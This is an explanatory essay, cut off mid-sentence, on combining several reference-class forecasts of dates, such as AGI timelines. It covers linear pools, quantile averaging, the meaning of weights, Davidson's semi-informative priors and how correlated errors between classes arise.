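# Combining reference-class timelines with inside-view forecasts when the reference classes are correlated

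## Reference classes, inside views and forecasts of dates

Reference class forecasting uses the outcomes of similar past cases to predict how long a project will take, what it will cost or when an event will happen. Often several groups of past cases look relevant but suggest different answers. A forecaster who wants to know when engineers will finish a new kind of machine might look at earlier machines of the same general type, other projects of the same laboratory, goals that scientists once called ambitious but feasible, and technologies that changed whole economies. Suppose these four groups suggest waits of 20, 28, 36 and 44 years. To get one distribution over dates, forecasters commonly average the four and then adjust the result for whatever they know about the machine itself. But the groups may not be four separate pieces of evidence. They can share members, data or an assumption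 about how fast research moves, so all four estimates can be too early or too late together while appearing to confirm one another.

### The outside view and the inside view

The distinction behind the method goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Department of Defense that became a journal article in 1979, they separated singular information, which is evidence about the particular case, from distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. If the task is to predict a new novel's sales, the author, style and plot are singular information, while the sales figures of other novels are distributional information. They reported that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

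Scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even after years of missing their own schedules. Kahneman and Tversky explained this "planning fallacy" partly by people's tendency to underestimate the combined chance of many unlikely problems. Builders finish on time only if no delivery comes late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but if there are ten independent ones, each with a 5% chance, there is about a 40% chance that at least one occurs. A planner who looks at how long similar projects took does not have to predict which problems will occur, because those durations already include delays from strikes and bad weather.

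Kahneman and Tversky called the two approaches internal and external. The names that forecasters use today appear in a later paper on business decisions, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, in which Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) traced overly optimistic forecasts to an "inside view" that anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. In *The Great Rationality Debate*, Tetlock and Mellers (2002) wrote that such a view includes the key players' intentions, the obstacles in their way, and the trends and scenarios that a forecaster can project from these.

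A reference class is a group of past cases similar enough to the case at hand for their outcomes to inform the forecast. An outside view is a forecast based on the outcomes of reference classes, without the details of the case. An inside view is a forecast based on those details, which include the case's causes, plans, trends and obstacles. Many people use "outside view" more loosely to include expert surveys, extrapolated trends, or even the feeling that a claim sounds too strange to be true. None of these starts from a class of past cases, so the narrower sense is the useful one here.

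The best-known illustration is Kahneman and Lovallo's account of a team Kahneman belonged to in 1976, which was writing a curriculum on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, Kahneman asked everyone to write down how many months they still needed to complete a draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a member who was an expert in curriculum development to think of other teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of those teams had given up, and that he could recall none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He thought this team was, if anything, slightly below average. He had presumably just written down an estimate in the same range as everyone else's, even though he already knew how the reference class had fared. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

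In a later account in *McKinsey Quarterly*, Kahneman called the accuracy of the outside view in this case "surely a fluke" and did not treat the eight years as proof of the method. He claimed only that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies. Even that claim counts heavily against an estimate of 18 to 30 months.

### Why one case belongs to many classes

The curriculum team had one obvious class to consult, but most forecasters have several. Every case has many properties, and each property puts it in a different group of past cases with a different record. Kahneman and Tversky describe a publisher who wants to predict the sales of a book. The class could be hard-cover novels in general, books on the same topic, or earlier books by the same author. Hard-cover novels offer plenty of data but vary widely. The author's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but there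 may be only a handful of them, and the new book could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them did. Kahneman and Tversky thought that books on the same topic might be the best compromise, but choosing a class takes judgement as well as sales figures.

Philosophers call the problem of choosing a class for a case the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who held that a probability is a long-run frequency within a class, recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That advice doesn't settle which class to use when a case belongs to two classes with different frequencies and nobody has data on their overlap. Reichenbach held that nothing can be inferred in that situation and that one has to collect data on the overlap. A forecaster who must give a date for something new usually has no such data to collect.

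Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that variants of the problem arise for versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts of probability, as well as for frequentism. Modern statistical tools do not remove the problem for a single event. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) deals with systems that predict many individual probabilities at once, where the number of predictions helps to contain the problem in a way that is not available to someone forecasting one date.

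People who choose different reference classes can each claim to be taking the outside view. One person forecasts the effects of the Internet from the invention of agriculture, and another from television. The LessWrong wiki entry *Inside Outside View* reports that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to this kind of argument and calls it "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky also pointed out that the experiments in which the outside view did well used new cases that closely resembled the old ones, such as this year's Christmas shopping and last year's, which are much more alike than the Internet and agriculture.

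One response is to stop looking for the right class and use several. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost, supply a documented case. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked what a person should believe about the date of AGI who knew only that a research field had pursued it since 1956, how much effort had gone in, and that nobody had succeeded by the end of 2020. Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, the shorter account of the same work, gives the four classes:

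- ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop, which got the most weight and suggested a probability of at least 1% by 2036;
- technologies that transformed work and society, of which Davidson counted two good candidates in 10,000 years, and which suggested at most 9%;
- other exciting technologies that researchers are now working towards, which also suggested at most 9%;
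- notable mathematical conjectures, which suggested 6% and got the least weight.

Davidson mixed reference classes that pointed to high probabilities with classes that pointed to low ones, so that the result would depend less on the choice of any one class. The central estimate from the four classes was 4% by 2036. It rose to 8% after Davidson adjusted for the fast growth in researchers and computing power and for some other considerations. Davidson made these estimates in 2021 and deliberately left out how capable AI systems had become. Reviewers of the report proposed further classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality or flying to the moon, so the choice of four is fairly arbitrary too.

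It is debatable whether reference classes can help forecast the date of AGI. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example of an essentially unique problem, one with little or no relevant distributional information, where the expert has to rely on singular information. By that reasoning, the date of AGI would be a poor subject for an outside view. But they also noted that changing the question can produce a class where none seemed to exist. For example, development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost, but easier to compare by the percentage by which they overran their budgets. Kahneman and Lovallo warned that people treat important problems as unique even when they have information that could support an outside view. Perhaps the fairest position is that loose classes still carry some information, each with a large error. The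 combined value of four such classes then depends on whether their errors are independent.

### How to write a forecast of a date

A single year is a poor forecast because it doesn't show how wrong it might be. A fuller forecast gives the probability that the event will have happened by the end of each year. This probability can only stay level or rise from one year to the next. Davidson's central forecast, for instance, was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

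A forecaster can summarize such a curve with a few figures. The median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the date at which the chance is 10% to the date at which it is 90%. The mean is the average waiting time, with each possible wait weighted by its probability. The variance is the average squared difference between each possible wait and the mean, using the same weights. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. It is easier to interpret because it is in years rather than squared years, but variances are easier to calculate with because the variance of a sum of uncorrelated quantities is the sum of their variances.

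If an event might never happen, the curve levels off below 100%. Suppose, in the curriculum example, that the 60% of teams that finished did so evenly between year 7 and year 10. The chance of a finished curriculum is then zero up to year 7, 20% by year 8, 40% by year 9, and 60% from year 10 onward. The median is 9.5 years, a year later than the median for the teams that finished. The 80% interval starts at 7.5 years but has no end, because the chance never reaches 90%. One can give a finite mean and variance only by calculating them for the teams that finished and stating the chance of never finishing separately. Davidson also allowed for "never", with an initial weight of 10% on AGI being impossible in the central case and 20% in the most cautious one. The chance of AGI by 2100 in Davidson's forecast is only 20%, so the median is after 2100, if it exists.

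Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Over many forecasts, calibrated 80% intervals contain the true date about 80% of the time. People's intervals tend to be much too narrow. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky summarised, the true value typically fell outside people's 98% intervals in more than 25% of cases, when it should have done so in 2%. Weather forecasters who predicted the next day's temperature did far better, and Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to repetition and prompt feedback. People forecasting a technology decades away do not get that repetition or prompt feedback.

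### Correlation

Two quantities are correlated when one tends to be above its average at the times when the other is above its own. Take two colleagues who live in different suburbs and drive to the same office over the same bridge. Each has private reasons for a slow morning, such as a child who will not get dressed, but when the bridge jams they both arrive late. Statisticians measure the strength of such a link on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 the two journey times rise and fall in exact proportion, at 0 they show no straight-line relation, and below 0 one tends to be long when the other is short. (Kahneman and Tversky used the same measure, taken between past predictions and outcomes, to decide how far to pull an expert's estimate back towards the class average.)

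Suppose a manager wants to know how long a drive normally takes, and asks two colleagues who crossed the same bridge that morning how long it took them. Their answers amount to fewer than two independent observations. If the bridge was jammed, both answers are too high, and their agreement doesn't reveal the error. A forecaster's estimates from several reference classes can go wrong in the same way. It therefore matters whether the errors in the estimates are correlated, which is a different question from whether the estimates are close together.

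### A running example

The example calculations use four equally weighted reference classes, which suggest mean waiting times of 20, 28, 36 and 44 years from now. Each of these means is called a class centre. Within each class, outcomes roughly follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, with a standard deviation of 12 years. The within-class variance, which measures how widely outcomes scatter inside one class, is therefore 12 × 12 = 144. About two thirds of the outcomes in a class fall within 12 years of its centre, and 80% fall within about 15 years, or 1.28 standard deviations.

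| Class centre (years from now) | 80% interval | Chance by year 10 | Chance by year 30 | Chance by year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 to 35 | 20% | 80% | 99% |
| 28 | 13 to 43 | 7% | 57% | 97% |
| 36 | 21 to 51 | 2% | 31% | 88% |
| 44 | 29 to 59 | under 1% | 12% | 69% |

All of these numbers are invented, and the normal curve is a simplification that keeps the arithmetic easy to check by hand. The curve extends without limit in both directions, so the class centred on 20 years puts almost 5% of its probability on dates that have already passed. Real waiting times also tend to have a longer tail on the late side, and the example assigns no probability to the event never happening. The classes in the table disagree widely. A forecaster who trusted only one would put the chance of the event within 30 years anywhere from 12% to 80%, depending on the class. The average of the four centres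 is 32 years, but finding how wide the distribution around it should be takes a separate calculation.

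## Averaging several reference classes into one distribution

### Averaging the probabilities at each date

The four classes in the running example give the event an 80%, 57%, 31% and 12% chance of happening within 30 years. The simplest way to combine these figures is to average them, which gives 45%. Doing the same for each year produces a new curve, which rises from 7% by year 10 to 88% by year 50. Statisticians call this a linear pool, or a mixture. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) describes it as the method people typically choose for combining probability distributions.

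In general, suppose there are k classes. Write Fᵢ(t) for the probability that the event happens by date t according to class i, and wᵢ for the weight of that class. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The linear pool is then

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₖFₖ(t)

The formula still works if the event might never happen. In the class that Kahneman's colleague remembered, about 40% of curriculum teams never finished. If a forecaster gives equal weight to that class and one in which every team finished, the pooled chance of never finishing is 20%.

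To find the variance of the pool, imagine drawing a date from it in two steps. Pick one of the classes at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then pick an outcome at random from that class. Call the outcome T, the centre of its class mᵢ, and the overall mean m, which is 32 years in the example. The distance from the outcome to the overall mean splits into two parts:

T − m = (T − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − m)

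Squaring this gives three terms. The square of the first part averages to the variance within the class, 144. The cross term, 2(T − mᵢ)(mᵢ − m), averages to zero because outcomes above the class centre balance those below it. The square of the second part is the same for every outcome in the class. For the class centred on 20 years it is 12 × 12 = 144, so the average squared distance from the overall mean is 144 + 144 = 288. The other three classes give 160, 160 and 288, and the average of all four is 224.

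The general formula, with σᵢ² for the variance within class i, is

variance of the pool = (w₁σ₁² + … + wₖσₖ²) + (w₁(m₁ − m)² + … + wₖ(mₖ − m)²)

The first bracket is the average within-class variance and the second is the between-class variance. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves the formula for equal weights. In the example, the variance is 144 + 80 = 224, so the standard deviation is 15.0 years, compared with 12 for any single class. The 80% interval runs from about year 13 to about year 51.

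The weights affect the pool's width as well as its centre. If the forecaster gives the four classes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, starting with the earliest, the mean falls from 32 to 28 years, the between-class variance falls to 64, and the pool's standard deviation falls to 14.4 years. The number of classes has no effect of its own. Eight equally weighted classes, two at each of the four centres, have the same pooled variance as four equally weighted classes, 224. Adding classes therefore narrows the pool only if the new centres lie closer to the average.

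### Averaging the dates at each probability

Another method is to average the dates at which the classes reach a given probability, rather than their probabilities at a given date. These dates are called quantiles, so the method is called quantile averaging. In the example, the four classes reach a 10% chance at years 5, 13, 21 and 29, which average to year 17. They reach 90% at years 35, 43, 51 and 59, which average to year 47. Doing this for every probability gives another bell curve, with the same mean as the linear pool but a standard deviation of only 12 years.

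| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 32 years | 32 years |
| Standard deviation | 15.0 years | 12 years |
| 80% interval | 13 to 51 | 17 to 47 |
| Chance by year 10 | 7% | 3% |
| Chance by year 30 | 45% | 43% |
| Chance by year 50 | 88% | 93% |

The two methods give nearly the same results in the middle of the distribution and differ most at the ends. The chance of an event by year 10 is more than twice as high with the linear pool as with the other method.

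Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that this pattern is general: the means are always equal, and the quantile average has the lower variance. As Cooke points out, this is because the quantile average's spread doesn't depend on how far apart the centres are. If the class centres in the example were twice as far from their average, at 8, 24, 40 and 56 years, the linear pool's standard deviation would rise to 21.5 years, but the quantile average's would still be 12.

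Cooke argues that quantile averaging suits interpolation between distributions. Suppose the four classes contain machines of steadily increasing complexity, and the new machine lies halfway along the scale. We then know that it belongs between the classes, rather than being unsure which one it belongs to. A sensible forecast would be a curve of ordinary width centred on 32 years, which is what the quantile average gives.

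When the classes are rival answers, the evidence on whether to use the quantile average or the linear pool is mixed. Lichtendahl and his colleagues used economists' probability forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They argued that the quantile average's shape can make it the better forecast even when the linear pool is already overconfident. Cooke's results were less favourable to the quantile average. He used 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered 580 questions from their own fields with known answers, and tested for each study whether the true answers fell between the percentiles of the combined distribution about as often as they should. The quantile average failed at the 5% level in 28 of the 49 studies, and the equally weighted linear pool failed in 2.

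Cooke's result is strong evidence that quantile averages of experts tend to be too narrow. It is weaker evidence that linear pools have the right width, because each study had only 7 to 21 of these questions, too few to detect a distribution that is moderately too wide. The experts were also poorly calibrated, with only 26% passing the same test individually, and a method that widens distributions will look good if the inputs are too narrow.

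Gneiting and Ranjan proved that if several forecasts differ from one another and each has the right width, their linear pool is too wide. Suppose a building project will take 36 months, plus or minus a legal delay and a technical delay, which are independent and each have a standard deviation of 10 months. One forecaster knows the legal delay, and another knows the technical delay. Each gives a calibrated forecast with a variance of 100 to cover the delay they don't know. On average, the difference between their centres adds another 50, so the variance of the pool is about 150. But the average of their two centres has a mean squared error of only 50, because each forecaster knows something that the other doesn't. Even the quantile average, with a variance of 100, is too wide here.

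Reference classes are quite unlike these two forecasters, because the curve for a class describes only how its members scattered and leaves out the possibility that the new machine has little in common with them. A forecaster has to allow for that possibility somewhere, and the distance between the class centres is a rough guide to how much to allow. So the linear pool seems the better default for reference classes, although how much of the between-class variance to keep depends on what the weights mean.

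### What a weight means

Forecasters often say that they give a class "40% weight" without saying what the 40% means. It could be the probability that the event will behave like a random member of that class, or it could be how much they trust the class as one of several noisy estimates of the same quantity. Both kinds of weight add up to 100% and can produce the same mean, but they require different calculations.

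A traveller hears that the next train will be one of four services, due in 20, 28, 36 or 44 minutes. The average wait is 32 minutes, but there may be no train at that time. Asking more people to read out the timetable won't reduce the uncertainty, because the traveller doesn't know which service is coming. If the traveller instead knows which train is coming, and four members of staff estimate that it will arrive in 20, 28, 36 and 44 minutes, then 32 minutes is a good estimate. Asking more staff would improve it, provided they don't all rely on the same faulty display.

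If the weights are probabilities that a class is the right one, the linear pool is exactly correct and the variance in the running example is 224. If the weights express trust in noisy readings, the only uncertainty about the distribution's centre is the error in the average of those readings. The squared distances of the four centres from their average of 32 add up to 320. Dividing by three gives an error variance of about 107 for one reading. The divisor is three rather than four because readings lie closer to their own average than to the true value. If the errors are independent, the error variance of the average is a quarter of that, or 27. Individual outcomes also vary around the true centre with a variance of 144, so the total variance is 171 and the standard deviation is 13.1 years. With sixteen independent readings of the same quality, the standard deviation would be 12.3 years,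 whereas under the probability interpretation it would stay at about 15 however many classes there were.

The interpretations also differ in how to set the weights. If a weight is the probability that a class is the right one, it depends on how closely the case resembles the class's members, and it is no higher with records of 500 members than with 20. If a weight is the trust placed in a reading, it does depend on the amount of data. For independent readings, the most precise average weights each one in inverse proportion to its error variance, so a reading with twice the error variance of another gets half the weight.

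The passage of time also affects weights that express probability differently from weights that express trust. Suppose the weights are probabilities, all 25% at the start, and 30 years pass without the event. The class centred on 20 years gave a 20% chance of such a long wait, while the class centred on 44 years gave 88%. Bayes' rule adjusts each weight in proportion to the probability its class gave to what happened, so the weights become 9%, 20%, 31% and 40%. If the weights express trust, the long wait is a reason to revise the estimate of the one true centre, but not to trust the reading of 44 years four times as much as the reading of 20.

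Statisticians have argued about a similar distinction for decades. *Combining forecasts*, a literature review by Clemen (1989), describes Derek Bunn's method of weighting each forecast by the probability that it will outperform the others. Bunn and Simon French then debated whether to use those probabilities or the probability that each model represents the true process. The difference matters when every candidate is wrong. One forecast will always turn out closest, so the probabilities of outperforming can add up to 100% even if no model is true. The probabilities that each reference class is the right one add up to 100% only if the list of classes is complete, which it rarely is.

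*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the probability interpretation to experts. If one expert gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and you don't know which to trust, the post recommends averaging the probabilities, which gives 5.5%, over averaging the log odds, which gives about 3.2%. This advice fits someone who thinks one of the two experts is right, but it fits less well if each expert has seen a different part of the evidence.

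A forecaster can tell which meaning applies by imagining that one class turned out to match the case very well. The weights are probabilities if the other classes would then be irrelevant, and they express trust if those classes would still help narrow down the answer. Many real cases combine the two meanings, and forecasters often use equal weights to avoid the question. Equal weights have a good record for averaging point forecasts. Clemen reports that in a competition on 1,001 economic time series, organised by Spyros Makridakis, a simple average did better than the other combination the organisers tried, and both did well compared with the individual methods. But that record concerns the accuracy of the average and doesn't settle how wide the distribution around it should be.

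### Davidson's four classes

Davidson's 2021 report on AGI is a detailed example of combining reference classes in practice. Davidson used the classes to inform one input to a single model, rather than writing down a curve for each class and pooling the curves.

The model treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown probability p of producing AGI. It starts from a rule by Pierre-Simon Laplace, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the proportion of successes. By the end of 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI. With the two imaginary years added, the chance for the next year is 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 is 20%. Davidson thought this was far too high. The same rule implies that researchers in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within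 a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten.

He therefore let the imaginary record vary. Let the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the very first year, be 1/N, and let v be the number of imaginary successes, which Davidson called virtual successes. The imaginary record then contains v successes in v × N years. After n real years of failure, it contains v successes in v × N + n years. Dividing both numbers by v gives the chance of success in the next year:

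E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

E is the expected value of p. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. A larger N means the forecaster expected the problem to be harder from the start. If the forecaster was more confident in that expectation, v is larger and each failure lowers the estimate less. With N = 100 and one virtual success (v = 1), 100 years of failure lower the yearly chance from 1/100 to 1/200. With ten virtual successes, they lower it only to 1/110. Davidson preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1, and used 1 for most of his report.

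The resulting distribution over waiting times is called beta-geometric, because the wait until the first success has a geometric distribution when p is constant, and a beta distribution describes the uncertainty about p. With one virtual success, the chance of success within the first n years is n/(N + n − 1), which reaches 50% after N − 1 years. The chance that success has still not occurred then falls so slowly that the mean waiting time is infinite. The variance formula for the linear pool therefore cannot be used for such a distribution, but one can still average the probabilities for each date.

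The formula for the first n years let Davidson translate a statement about a reference class into a value of N. If it seems reasonable to give an ambitious research field a 25% chance of reaching its central aim within 100 years, N has to be about 300. Davidson derived these figures from the four classes:

| Reference class | Basis for the figure | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
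|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field is trying to develop | 11 past successes, with a median completion time of 75 years | above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a conservative estimate and 1/50 on an optimistic one | most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | two such events, with the chance of another rising in step with technological progress | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
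| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | about ten such technologies, of which Davidson expected fewer than 0.5 to succeed in ten years | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a more aggressive bound | weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | data from the research group AI Impacts on how long conjectures stay open | about 1/170 | least informative |

The best data came from the least relevant class. The most relevant class had a list of successes that Davidson had picked out because they were successes, and he tried to correct for this in the conservative estimate. Two of the four classes gave only upper bounds, and there is no way to average "below 1/130" with "about 1/170" unless one first turns the bound into a distribution. (The classes also overlap, since a technology can be ambitious and transformative at once.)

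Davidson described a general procedure in which the forecaster weights each class by its relevance and combines the results, with or without a formal weighted sum. For AGI he wrote that he "did not find it useful to use a precise formula". He favoured a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 and said that if he had to pick one number it would be about 1/300, perhaps higher. He thought that reasonable people could differ from his figures for the individual classes by a factor of three or more. With one virtual success, 64 years of failure and 16 years to go, the chance of AGI by 2036 works out at 16/(N + 79). The table sets these results, which match Davidson's, beside the chance in 1956 of reaching AGI within 100 years:

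| First-trial probability | Chance in 1956 of AGI within 100 years | Chance in 2020 of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/200 | 33% | 5.7% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/500 | 17% | 2.8% |
| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| 1/2000 | 4.8% | 0.77% |
| 1/3000 | 3.2% | 0.52% |

Davidson's 4% is the chance of AGI by 2036, and the first-trial probability behind it is about 0.3%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to his report, mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability. Davidson considered only the first significant figure meaningful. The bounds in his shorter account, at least 1% for ambitious technologies and at most 9% for transformative ones, are slightly higher than the 0.5% and 8% that the model gives for first-trial probabilities of 1/3000 and 1/130.

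Davidson didn't use a formula, so his result depends on his judgement, but a formula would also have required judgement because he would have had to decide what to average. Suppose one class suggests a first-trial probability of 1/100, another suggests 1/1000, and both get equal weight. Averaging the two first-trial probabilities gives 1/182, and a 6.1% chance of AGI by 2036. Averaging the two chances by 2036, 8.9% and 1.5%, gives 5.2%. If the weights are the probabilities in 1956 that each class was the right one, the 64 years of failure should also have raised the harder class's weight from 50% to 61%, which lowers that average to 4.4%. Taking the geometric mean of the first-trial probabilities, which is their midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives about 1/316, and a 4.0% chance by 2036. All four methods are defensible ways to give both classes equal weight.

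Davidson did use explicit weights at a later stage, where he treated them as probabilities. Besides calendar years, he defined trials by growth in the total work of AI researchers and by growth in the computing power of the largest AI systems. The central estimates for 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researchers' work and 15% with computing power. In the central case, he gave each version an initial weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. The average using these initial weights is 8.1%. Davidson's central estimate was also about 8%, after he adjusted the weights for how surprising the failures up to 2020 were under each version and gave some weight to the idea that serious efforts began only in 2000.

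Disagreement between the reference classes also affected the number of virtual successes in the model. Davidson noted that if AGI has possible links to several classes, and difficulty varies both between and within them, the forecaster should be less certain about p and use fewer virtual successes. The variance formula for the linear pool includes the same two sources of spread, but here they lower the forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, going from 1 virtual success to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 6.4%, because a forecaster who is less sure about p learns more from 64 years of failure. With 1/300, the chance falls only from 4.2% to 3.6%. Davidson judged these differences small compared with the uncertainty about the first-trial probability.

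### Averaging a large number of classes by formula

Two years later, Zach Freitas-Groff took the opposite approach in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), using far more classes and an explicit formula. He asked how likely superhuman AGI was to cause human extinction, and what share of humanity's resources it would come to control. He collected dozens of classes or more, grouped under headings such as newly dominant species, known extinction risks, governments and corporations, earlier inventions, existing AI systems, and defective products. For each group he reported the lowest and highest figures, a weighted arithmetic mean and a weighted geometric mean. He replaced values of exactly 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value and gave less weight to classes that seemed intuitively less relevant.

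The choice of mean made a large difference. In the classes about species dying out because a more intelligent species arises, the figures ranged from 0 to 67%, with an arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a geometric mean of 0.524%, about thirteen times lower. A geometric mean multiplies the values together, so a few tiny ones pull it down sharply, while an arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest values. For product defect rates, which ranged from about 2 in 10 billion to 58.5%, the two means differed by a factor of 35. Overall, Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with means from about 0.03% to 4%.

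Some of the averages cannot be right. For the share of the economy that AI might automate, the document gives a minimum of 34.3%, an arithmetic mean of 30.5% and a geometric mean of 55.8%. But an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, and the arithmetic mean of positive numbers can't be lower than their geometric mean when both use the same weights. Either the weights did not add up to 1 or the figures came from different sets of classes. Freitas-Groff called the exercise rough and non-academic, and the error doesn't discredit the approach. Readers can at least check an explicit formula for errors, but they can't check Davidson's 1/300 that way.

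Using more classes did not narrow the estimate either. The range for extinction spans a factor of more than a thousand, compared with a factor of ten in Davidson's preferred range for the first-trial probability. Freitas-Groff thought the spread was informative because it shows which classes someone must rely on to reach a high or a low estimate. Someone who expects AGI to treat humans as humans have treated other species will get a much higher figure than someone who bases the estimate on asteroids and supernovae.

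### Tests of using several past cases

A few experiments in business and politics have tested whether people forecast better when they use several past cases instead of one or two. These experiments deal with single outcomes, not distributions over dates.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that a reference class of similar private-equity deals did better than the few analogies that a decision maker already knew. For film revenues, they compared statistical regression with a method they called similarity-based forecasting, which combines a reference class with judgements about how similar each past case is to the new one. The similarity-based forecasts were more accurate, which gives some support to weighting past cases by relevance, as Davidson recommended for whole classes.

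McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar private-equity experiment. Members of an investment team forecast the return on a current investment by tracing its path from beginning to end, and their median forecast was about 50%. They then listed categories of similar investments with their average returns. Their forecast was more than double the average return on the most similar investments. The gap suggests optimism, but only the investment's eventual return would show whether the forecast or the class average was closer. The article also claims that the correct reference class can reduce estimation errors by 70%. That is a best case, since a forecaster doesn't know in advance which class is correct. In practice, people use very few cases. The head of a film studio told the magazine's writers that he typically used one comparable film to forecast revenue and had never used more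 than two.

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested a more structured procedure in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). They gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts and asked what the parties would decide. Experts who used their own judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. Green and Armstrong then used a rule to turn these ratings into forecasts, and 46% of those forecasts were right. The forecasts were right 60% of the time when the expert could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. The second analogy may not have caused the increase, because the number of analogies was not assigned at random. Experts who can recall two similar conflicts, and took part in one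 of them, probably know more about conflicts than other experts do.

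## What makes reference classes correlated

Adding another past case or class of cases improves a forecast only to the extent that it can be wrong independently of those already in use. Davidson admitted that each of his arguments about AGI was fairly weak, but hoped that several, each from a different reference class, would together help to triangulate a reasonable figure. That works if the arguments are weak for different reasons, but four arguments that share the same weakness may be little better than one.

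### Errors rather than resemblance

Suppose there is a correct centre for the case at hand, the average wait one would observe if the project could somehow run many times over. Call it μ. The error of a class centre is its distance from μ. One part of that error, the shared error s, is the same for every class. The rest, the own error uᵢ, belongs to class i alone:

mᵢ = μ + s + uᵢ

The error correlation, written ρ, is the proportion of the error variance that is shared. If the own errors are independent of each other and of s, and all have the same variance, then

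ρ = variance of s / (variance of s + variance of u)

If the shared error has a standard deviation of 6 years and each class's own error has a standard deviation of 8 years, ρ is 36/(36 + 64) = 0.36. Subtracting one class centre from another cancels μ and the shared error s, leaving only the difference between the two classes' own errors. We therefore can't estimate the shared error by comparing classes, however many there are.

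In any single forecast s is a fixed number, and its variance describes the forecaster's uncertainty about that number. To test whether the errors in two class centres are correlated, the forecaster can imagine learning that one centre is ten years too early. If this news would make them expect the other centre to be too early as well, the errors are correlated.

Reference classes that resemble each other can still have independent errors. Suppose we draw two random samples of ten tunnels from a complete register, with no tunnel in both. The samples are as alike as two classes can be, but if the new project is a tunnel of the same kind, the error in each average comes only from random sampling. Conversely, classes with little in common, such as vaccines and fighter aircraft, can have correlated errors. If the records for both leave out programmes that governments cancelled, both will make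 success look too likely.

### Shared members

Overlap is easiest to calculate between classes that share cases. Let one class have n₁ cases and the other n₂, with m cases in both. If the waits in individual cases are independent and have the same variance σ², the averages of the two classes have variances σ²/n₁ and σ²/n₂.

Only the common cases make the two averages vary together. Each common case has a weight of 1/n₁ in one average and 1/n₂ in the other, so it adds σ²/(n₁n₂) to their covariance. All m of them add mσ²/(n₁n₂). A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which here is σ²/√(n₁n₂). The result is

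correlation of the sampling errors = m/√(n₁n₂)

If two reference classes are the same size, the correlation between their records is the share of cases they have in common. If one class is inside the other, the correlation is the square root of the ratio of the smaller size to the larger. Suppose a forecaster has records of 15 earlier machines, 5 of them from the laboratory now building the new one. The correlation between the laboratory's record and the record of all 15 is then 5/√75 ≈ 0.58.

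Averaging these two records can even make the estimate less accurate. With the standard deviation of 12 years from the running example, the average of all 15 machines has an error variance of 9.6. An equally weighted average of the two classes has an error variance of 14.4, because it gives each of the laboratory's machines four times the weight of any other. If sampling error were the only problem, the forecaster should ignore the smaller class. Forecasters usually keep it because the laboratory may be unusually fast or slow, a possibility the formula doesn't cover.

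### Shared data

Reference classes with no members in common can still be correlated because they draw on the same records. If a database dates every project from its public announcement, but engineers typically work for three years before announcing anything, the waits in every class drawn from that database will typically be three years too short. Adding more projects from the database reduces sampling error but does not correct this bias. *Combining Overlapping Information*, a paper on decision analysis, addresses the same problem for experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information.

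A recent example concerns a trend rather than a reference class, but the overlap is easy to trace. METR, a research non-profit, estimates how long software tasks take people and then tests AI systems on the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines the 50% time horizon of an AI system as the time humans typically take on tasks that the system completes half the time. Between April and June 2026, three other organisations stated that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling about every four months:

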